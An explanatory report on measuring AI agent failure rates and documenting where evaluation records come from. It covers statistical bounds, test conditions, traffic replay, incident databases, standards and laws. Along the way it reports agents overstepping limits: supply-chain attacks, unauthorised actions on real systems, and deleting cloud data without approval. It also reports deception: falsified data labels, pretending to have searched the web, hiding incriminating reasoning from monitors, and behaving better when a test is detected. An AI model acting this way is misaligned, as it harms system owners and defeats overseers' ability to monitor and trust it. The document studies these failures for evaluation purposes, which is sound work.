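uncaught failures = number of tasks × failure rate × share of failures not caught

A hypothetical company plans to give an agent 100,000 tasks a year. Its records show a failure rate of 2%, and in a trial its staff caught 90% of the failures. The company can expect 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 200 uncaught failures a year.

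But both figures have provenance problems. The test tasks left out the company's messier work, and the failure rate on its full workload is 6%. The staff in the trial knew someone was watching, and in ordinary work they catch only 60% of failures. The real number of uncaught failures is 100,000 × 0.06 × 0.40 = 2,400.

| Failure rate | Uncaught if staff catch 90% | Uncaught if staff catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
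| 2% | 200 | 800 |
| 6% | 600 | 2,400 |

One error makes the estimate three times too low and the other four times too low, so together they make it 12 times too low. If a reviewer corrected only one, the estimate would still be three or four times too low. Errors can also partly cancel out. If the tests had been harder than the company's work and the true failure rate were 1%, the answer would be 400.

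The catch rate has to be a share of failures, not an average over tasks. The difference matters when people miss more mistakes on the tasks where the agent makes more of them, as in this invented breakdown of the same workload:

| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Share caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 95% | 40 |
| Hard | 20,000 | 6% | 1,200 | 70% | 360 |
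| All | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 80% | 400 |

Averaging the two catch rates over all tasks gives 90%, and the formula then gives 200 uncaught failures, half the real number.

### When the records contain no failures

Serious failures are often so rare that a test finds none. The failure rate may still be above zero, but the clean runs do set an upper limit on it. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

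upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. Over 100,000 tasks, that still allows for about 300 failures.

The bound is much higher if the runs aren't independent. For example, if the 1,000 runs are 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and all the attempts at a task end the same way, the evaluator has only 50 independent results. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or nearly 6%.

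Real data usually fall in between. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task.

| Correlation within a task (ρ) | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

The clean runs can't be used to estimate ρ because they all have the same outcome, so the evidence has to come from other behaviour or other models. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores how consistently 15 agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task, from 0 for an even split to 1 for identical outcomes. The agents score between 0.55 and 0.87, so repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. Rare misbehaviour might be less consistent than ordinary success, but assuming so would be risky.

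Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, repeatedly ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompts explained what harm inaccurate data would do. If those 20,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the falsification rate would be 0.015%. That is a fair bound for this task with these prompts, but very weak evidence about other tasks, because all the runs used the same one.

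An agent can also look safe because it never reached the dangerous step. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested agents for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. A safety criterion might be that an email doesn't reveal someone's health information. If the agent never sent the email, they marked the criterion "not applicable", left it out of the safety score, and tracked how often this happened. If only 200 of 1,000 clean runs reached the risky step, the upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity is 1.5% instead of 0.3%. A more capable agent would reach that step more often.

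Refusals have the same effect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research by any of the four models it tested. But two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused to engage with the research tasks.

All these bounds assume that the test tasks resemble the tasks in deployment. If a tenth of the deployed agent's tasks are of a kind that the tests left out, the records can't rule out any failure rate on that tenth, just as they can't for tasks with missing outcomes. The upper bound for all tasks becomes roughly 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10%, and repeating the old tests will barely lower it.

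### Report the test conditions with the rate

Test conditions can change a failure rate as much as the choice of model can. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on whether GPT-6 Astra attacks out-of-bounds targets. The model had to solve difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In some runs it carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

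OpenAI's system card, first published on 3 September, gives different figures for AISI's test. Astra took such out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% may cover different challenges or count different actions. In OpenAI's own test, which planted a tempting target next to very hard security problems, Astra never attacked the target, while Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs.

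Someone could quote 29.2%, 12%, 0.4% or 0% as the rate at which Astra attacks things it shouldn't, and each figure would be right for its own test. A usable figure includes the count and the test conditions, such as "60 of 499 runs, with cyber classifiers off, simulated tools, and instructions that didn't mention the internet".

**Safeguards.** AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, which is reasonable for measuring what the model itself tends to do. In the risk chain, such a result gives the failure rate, and the share caught by the classifiers has to be measured separately. If a test leaves the safeguards on, its failure rate already includes their effect, so an analyst who then subtracts the blocked attacks counts the safeguards twice.

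Safeguards can also help one model more than another. In OpenAI's tests of office work, a policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Sol's rate was about 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it.

**Simulated people and targets.** Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A real supervisor might have said no, so the measured rate may be too high for an agent with an attentive user. The rate is more relevant to an agent that runs overnight unsupervised.

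Other language models generated all the responses from the simulated tools, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about how it would behave on real systems. But a model that thinks it is in a test may still do harm. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond what they were allowed to do. AISI was still running experiments on this when the system card came out.

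A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested, and OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Apollo found that 50.6% of Astra's samples at its highest reasoning setting included a statement that it was being evaluated. Because of this, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Dropping the runs in which a model mentions a test is a useful check, but it can't remove runs in which the model detected the test without mentioning it.

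**Budget and starting position.** In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A 24-hour limit would therefore have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

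Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. But AISI thinks better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The 23 successes all come from one small network. They show that these models can reliably break into that network, but another might have no weaknesses, or only ones the models can't find. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

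Testing on real products removes one of these differences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a suite that uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of the suite's easy challenges, up from 14% for Sol. But an evaluator still chose these tasks, and the results don't measure how often anyone will try such an attack.

### Replay real traffic

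Another way to make tests resemble deployment is to build them from deployment records. OpenAI already had tests made from real user prompts, but it had selected prompts that its models handled badly, so their error rates were never meant to match ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled conversations uniformly instead. Their method has five steps:

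1. Pick a random user message from real conversations with an earlier model, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use language-model graders to count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

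The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If the company in the opening example forecast 200 uncaught failures, and that forecast could be off by up to a factor of five, the real number could be from 40 to 1,000.

The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for the older tests. But it wasn't more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute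 most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live product.

Replaying traffic makes a test much harder for a model to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

The sample still leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It is also too small to reliably include the rarest events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

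Outside researchers can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, while forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data were off by a factor of 1.75. OpenAI notes that chats people shared voluntarily may not represent more sensitive uses.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the same approach on agents. It replayed the final turn of 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, with a language model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). At Astra's rate, 100,000 similar tasks would produce about 63 flags, or roughly 43 to 88 allowing for chance alone.

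The fall of about half is uncertain because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The monitor's accuracy may therefore differ between the two models. If it caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's (both figures are invented), the real fall would be about 30%. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

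### What incident databases can establish

Incident databases include only failures that someone noticed and reported publicly, and those that rely on the news include only failures that a journalist covered. The number of entries is therefore the number of tasks × the failure rate × the chance that a failure gets reported. A rising count could come from a change in any of the three.

Two invented agents show why neither the count nor the reported rate is enough:

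| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 30 | 10 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 1 million |
| Reported failures per million tasks | 3 | 10 |
| Chance that a failure gets reported | 10% | 50% |
| Actual failures per million tasks | 30 | 20 |

Agent A has more entries, Agent B has the higher reported rate, and Agent A has the higher actual rate. Most databases contain only the first row.

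The entries may not even describe harm. The OECD's monitor logs both incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records the model's launch. Another entry from four days later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), covers allegedly missing citations to mathematical research and, again, the model's hacking ability. Counting both as failures would mostly measure press attention.

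Incident reports can still show that a kind of failure happens outside simulations, which simulated runs cannot. In September 2026, for example, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government statistics portal. Reports also give a minimum count of failures and often describe how they happened. AISI designed its supply-chain test around earlier incidents and considers them a valuable source for evaluations, but adds that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown.

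Incident records occasionally include a measure of exposure, such as the number of runs. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against real systems and people. AISI had tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs, and OpenAI says investigators identified 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Therefore, at most 19 of the 122 runs (16%) produced an event, and the number is lower if any run produced more than one.

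Even this rate applies only to unusual conditions, in which the agents had live internet access and Sol's cyber classifiers were off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the tasks were also deliberately hard, and that configuration errors sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed, so difficulty doesn't explain every violation.

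### From benchmark scores to expected harm

For misuse, the chain has to include the people who would use the agent to do harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) complains that developers' system cards measure dangerous capabilities without translating them into real-world harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempt that translation for nine kinds of cyberattack, using this formula:

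expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several steps that must all work, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each step. The team first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI. It then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities.

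| Part of the estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Benchmark scores |
| Risk without AI | Crime and security data, case studies and expert review |
| How a score changes each factor | Nine experts for one scenario; a language model for the others |
| Range around the result | Random draws from the ranges that the experts or the language model gave |

Only the first two rows draw on data, and even there the team had to fill gaps with judgement. No dataset records how many more ransomware attacks succeed once an AI can solve a given Cybench problem, so the third row is opinion. The range in the fourth row shows how unsure the estimators are, and it could exclude the true value if they share a mistaken belief. The team approached 43 experts, and nine accepted.

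Multiplying an expert's estimates of several factors magnifies disagreement between experts. If one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 20% and another thinks it raises each by 50%, the first expects losses to double and the second expects them to grow fivefold.

The language model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. Its probabilities matched people's fairly well, with an average difference of less than 6%, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than theirs. For the one scenario that both assessed, the estimated increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two other scenarios, the model's answers implied that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because Claude gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which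 cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

Problems in the benchmark records also affect the risk estimate. The models measure an AI's ability by the hardest task it can complete, so a leaked answer to one hard Cybench challenge could raise several factors at once.

### Whether to publish a number

Murray and colleagues publish detailed results but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks the estimated loss is too high can point to the number of attackers or the damage per attack, but couldn't do so with a label like "moderate risk". Even without an estimate, a company has to decide whether to release an agent, and its decision will still depend on guesses about the same factors. People can also check numbers later, as Williams and colleagues did with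 their forecasts.

The argument for withholding a number is that people will use it even if it is weak. Readers tend to repeat the central figure and drop the range, and the range often covers only chance or disagreement among experts, not the ways the records might be unrepresentative. A weak estimate that falls below a regulator's threshold could also do harm by making an untested system look as if it had passed.

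A wide range is worth publishing if it could settle a decision or show what to measure next. For the invented company, a failure rate of 2% to 6% and a catch rate of 60% to 90% give between 200 and 2,400 uncaught failures a year. The company can go ahead if it can tolerate 5,000, but shouldn't if it can tolerate only 100. If its limit is 1,000, the range doesn't settle the decision, but the company could plant known errors to measure the catch rate. A result near 90% would narrow the range to between 200 and 600, which is within the limit.

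Withholding the total makes more sense when one factor has no relevant records. If the company had never measured how many failures its staff catch, any figure for uncaught failures would depend mostly on the catch rate the analyst assumed. The company could still report that it expects 2,000 to 6,000 failures a year before any checking.

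## What existing standards and laws ask to be documented

Anyone who publishes a failure rate can also publish the history of the records behind it, and some laws now require part of that history. General standards for describing data include detailed questions about origin and selection, but their writers didn't have AI agents in mind. Guidance on AI evaluations deals more with how to run and score a test than with where its data came from, and nearly all of it is voluntary. The laws bind only some developers and mostly require results or summaries of results.

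### General standards for describing data

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, is a list of questions for the people who make a dataset. The questions include whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, how they chose it, whether they observed the data directly or somebody reported it to them, who collected it and over what period, and whether they kept the raw data after cleaning it. Whoever uploaded the 5,000-row Kaggle table of agents could have settled most of the doubts about it by answering these questions.

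A datasheet covers a whole dataset, which suits a collection of photographs better than one of agent runs. If half of the runs used a newer scaffold, or if unit tests graded some runs and a language model graded the rest, a single answer can easily hide the difference. The datasheet's questions also don't mention scaffolds or token limits.

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a standard in 2013, can describe each run separately. It has three basic terms:

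- An **entity** is a thing with a history, such as a file.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An **agent** is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

An AI agent can be an agent in this sense, but so can the evaluator who started it. Take the invented run in which Model A fixed a date-handling bug in a calendar program:

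| PROV term | In the calendar run |
|---|---|
| Entities | Task description, original code, log, patch, hidden tests, grade |
| Activities | The run on 14 May 2026; the grading |
| Agents | Model A with its scaffold; the evaluator; the person who approved the package |

PROV connects these with named relations. "Used" links the run to the task description and the original code. "WasGeneratedBy" links the log and the patch to the run, "wasAssociatedWith" links the run to Model A, and "actedOnBehalfOf" links Model A to the evaluator. Grading is a separate activity that used the patch and the hidden tests and generated the grade. If someone later finds a mistake in the tests, a program can follow the links and list every grade that depends on those tests.

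PROV can describe selection too. A publisher can record an activity that used 1,000 logs and generated a release of 500, so readers know that 500 are missing. But PROV doesn't require the publisher to record that activity, and it has no built-in term for inclusion probability. Complete links also don't prove that a run took place. For example, AgentSec's 30 synthetic sessions have provenance links, but no agent ran any of them.

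Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, is a format for describing a dataset's files, columns and licence so that software can load it. An optional extension has fields for how people collected and labelled the data. Kaggle and other hosts can generate the basic description automatically, so a dataset of unknown origin can have a valid Croissant file.

BenchmarkCards are standard descriptions of benchmarks, including details such as how the benchmark was built and how it scores answers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to fill in the cards from code repositories and papers. This saves work, but the tool can't fill in where a benchmark's data came from if nobody recorded it.

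### Guidance written for AI evaluations

Developers often publish safety test results in a system card or model report, a document that accompanies a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) provides a checklist for these documents. Its 28 criteria, grouped into six categories, include how evaluators built and graded the test, how they tried to get the model's best performance, and how well people did on the same questions. The first version applies only to chemical and biological evaluations. A developer could use much of it for a cybersecurity agent, but would probably have to add items on how evaluators counted cheating and what help people gave the agent during the runs.

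NIST has drafted a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, which does cover agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft on 30 January 2026. It came from NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. According to the summary in Smith's (2026) *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should document what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures that directly or only by proxy, and how they will use the result.

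The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each task alongside the total, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Readers can use the results for each task to reweight the types of task or drop individual tasks that turn out to be broken.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety. In τ-bench transcripts, the Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure across all models, which the final accuracy scores didn't reveal. They also want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of the same task and how severe the failures were, and to specify in their claims whether the agent is meant to work under supervision or alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough for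 a supervised agent but far too low for an unsupervised one.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The paper recommends that evaluators who refine their protocol between runs document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see whether an evaluator had tried ten prompts and reported only the best.

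The International Network's document excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to other work on agents, including the NIST draft and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. The NIST draft covers only automated benchmarks, so neither document covers how to document product logs or report an intervention rate.

NIST has also been drafting templates for public documentation. It originally considered covering AI systems, but its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) narrowed the scope to datasets and models. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center, an advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from how a system's components interact. The objection is especially strong for agents, because an agent's scaffold is neither a dataset nor a model.

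The templates in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026) still cover datasets and models. A collection of agent runs is a dataset, so its publisher could fill in the dataset template and add details of the scaffold. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September and plans to offer the final draft to a standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary standard (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*, 2026). *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), also a draft, does name agentic systems, but it is a method for designing an assessment rather than a list of details to publish.

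### What the laws require

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025; the European Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 |
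| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 |

The EU AI Act depends on benchmarks in several places. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will be fundamental to deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" and so are subject to extra requirements. Unrepresentative records could therefore put a model in the wrong legal category.

The EU AI Act generally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Where applicable, the documentation must cover the type and provenance of the data used for testing, and how the provider obtained, selected and filtered it. This is close to a definition of provenance, but it applies most naturally to the test tasks, so a provider could describe where 500 tasks came from without mentioning that it discarded 200 attempts at them. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe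 the evaluation criteria, metrics and results. Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are more specific about logs. Providers must keep test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and the systems must automatically record events while in use. But a system counts as high-risk largely because of what it is used for, such as hiring or credit scoring, so a general coding agent will usually fall outside these rules. The EU has also postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

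The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Providers that don't sign it must still comply with the Act in some other way. The International Network notes that the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be the log of a run. If a tenth of the runs had a serious fault, five logs would include a faulty run only about 41% of the time, compared with 96% for 30 logs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public gets at most a summary of the report.

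The main duties under California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require details about tasks, discarded runs or graders, so two companies could comply while publishing very different amounts of information.

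SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could still check a claim later.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further, requiring developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure. Replication requires knowing the tasks, the scaffold and the limits on each run, so this requirement would have covered much of an evaluation's provenance. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

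California's law doesn't require independent audits, but Illinois' SB 315 addresses them. How much an audit reveals about evaluation records depends on its scope. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own written safety framework could finish without reading any logs, while one who regrades 30 randomly chosen runs could find missing runs and grading errors that no published summary would reveal.

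### How much evaluators report in practice

Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and counted how often basic details were missing.

| Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks at least one basic setting | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% |
| Lacks the evaluation plan and limits | The combinations from agent benchmarks | 100% |
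| Share of documentation fields filled in (median) | 635 benchmarks | 10.7% |
| Only one party has reported a result | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |

The basic settings are the model's maximum output length and its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Documentation for agent benchmarks also needs to include the software that ran the evaluation, the plan and the limits.

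These figures cover only what reached the collection in a standard format, and evaluators have published more than that. Dubois and colleagues, for example, published their limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that nobody discloses limits for agents.

The 10.7% figure has a similar weakness. It corresponds to three of the 28 fields. Many of the other fields come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which had a matching card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark probably has no card, so the figure partly measures how many benchmarks the tool had covered. Even so, a reader who relies on such a collection to compare agents won't find the details there.

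For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers may disclose less, but some of the difference could come from how each result entered the collection. Evaluation software can export the settings along with the score, while a person who copies a score from a company's announcement may omit them.

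When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, two runs of the whole set will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time by chance alone. Readers need to know the number of tasks and runs to tell whether a difference between two organisations' scores is more than chance.

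Outside checks are less common for agent benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. In 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks, only the developer had reported a result, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

Studies of system cards can examine the original documents, which avoids losing details on the way into a database, but they are much smaller. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three came out before STREAM did, so the comparison provides a baseline but can't show whether developers have followed the standard. There appears to be no comparable count of how often evaluators report the number of runs they started or define an intervention.

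### Objections to disclosure

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything, but most of those reasons apply to the contents of tasks and logs, not to counts. An evaluator can report that it started 1,000 runs and left out 40 because a server failed without revealing anything about the users, the model's design or the test answers.

Filling in forms takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that checklists duplicate work teams already do for system cards and that developers haven't widely adopted this kind of documentation. They propose extracting the details automatically. That works well for agents, because the scaffold already has the model version, the limits and the time of each step. A person still has to explain why the evaluators chose these tasks and dropped some runs, but that may take only a few sentences. ISED, Canada's innovation department, adds in its post *What information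 should AI evaluators share?* that expectations should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact.

**Privacy.** Removing names from product logs may not be enough to protect users, since a project description can identify the person working on it. A company can instead publish totals and let an auditor read a random sample of logs under a confidentiality agreement. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

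The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supported exceptions for security, privacy and proprietary information in NIST's documentation templates. Exceptions are reasonable if readers can tell where a company has used them, as SB 53 requires. ISED suggests different amounts of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer.

Some tests already rely on confidential access. Edwards reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. With confidential access, the public has to trust the evaluator, but an auditor can reduce that problem by publishing how many records they checked, how they chose them and how many had errors.

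A full log of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it. For datasets with dangerous contents, ISED recommends that evaluators share how they created and validated the data, along with some metadata and possibly synthetic examples, labeled as synthetic.

**Contamination.** Later models may train on a published test, so ISED proposes keeping part of every benchmark private and comparing scores on the public and private parts. It argues that the private part must be large because developers can use the released tasks to generate similar training data.

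Statistical precision is another reason to keep many tasks private. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits a set of tasks, publishing 200 and keeping the rest private, and an agent succeeds on 80% of the public tasks and 65% of the private ones. With 200 private tasks, the 15-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 private tasks, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

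NIST now tests models on private data itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme in which outside experts submit datasets, developers submit models, and NIST reports the scores without letting anyone train on the data. The programme started with models that process images and text rather than agents. NIST intends to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

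Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. An evaluator could publish the tasks and logs after retiring the benchmark, when a leak no longer matters. But by then people may have relied on the scores for years, so independent reviewers should also see a random sample of the tasks before anyone uses the results.

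## Write a provenance statement, field by field

No single standard or law covers everything a reader needs to know to judge a figure about AI agents, so the provenance statement in the two tables below combines several. No standards body has adopted this statement. An asterisk marks each field based on a published recommendation. Evaluators could attach the completed statement to a risk study or governance assessment as an appendix of a page or two.

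A writer who can't fill in a field should enter "unknown" and drop the claim in the last column.

### The minimum set, for any published figure

| Field | What to write | Error it exposes | Claim to drop if it's missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source* | First publisher; whether the records are real, simulated or mixed, and how many of each | Mistaking generated records for real runs | Any claim about what agents do |
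| Dates* | When the runs took place | Applying old results to new models or a changed product | "Current agents can…" |
| Model, scaffold and safeguards* | Exact version; tools; token and time limits; permission settings; which safeguards were on | Crediting the model with effects of its set-up | That one model is better or safer than another |
| Target population* | The tasks, users and set-ups that the figure describes | Treating a benchmark score as a result about everyday work | Any claim beyond the runs in the dataset |
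| Selection of tasks and people* | Who chose them, by what rule, and who could refuse | Selection bias | "On average" or "typically" |
| Runs | How many runs started, how many the evaluators excluded and why, and how many they report | Hiding failures; publishing the best of several attempts | Any rate for all runs, as opposed to the reported ones |
| Grader* | The definition of success, and who or what applied it | Treating a passed test as a finished job | "Completed the task" |
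| Intervention, if the figure counts it | Which acts count; the unit; which acts leave no trace in the log | Counting approvals as rescues, or unnoticed mistakes as good work | "Needed help" or "worked alone" |

### The fuller set, for decisions on deployment or regulation

These fields come on top of the minimum set.

| Field | What to write | Error it exposes | Claim to drop if it's missing |
|---|---|---|---|
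| Collector and funding* | Who gathered the records, who paid, and who could block publication | Choices that favour the collector | That the evidence is independent |
| Grader's measured error* | How many runs people regraded, and the shares of false passes and false fails for each model | A biased success rate or a wrong ranking | That a small difference between agents is real |
| Processing and merging* | Every filter and weight; how the analysts combined sources with different units | Duplicates, lost records or a changed mix of tasks | Any total or trend across the combined sources |
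| Access to logs* | Who can read them, and how many an outsider has checked | Records with no run behind them; cheating | That anyone has verified the result |
| Known gaps* | What is missing, which way it probably shifts the figure, and how far | Trusting a confidence interval that covers only chance | That a risk is below a stated limit |

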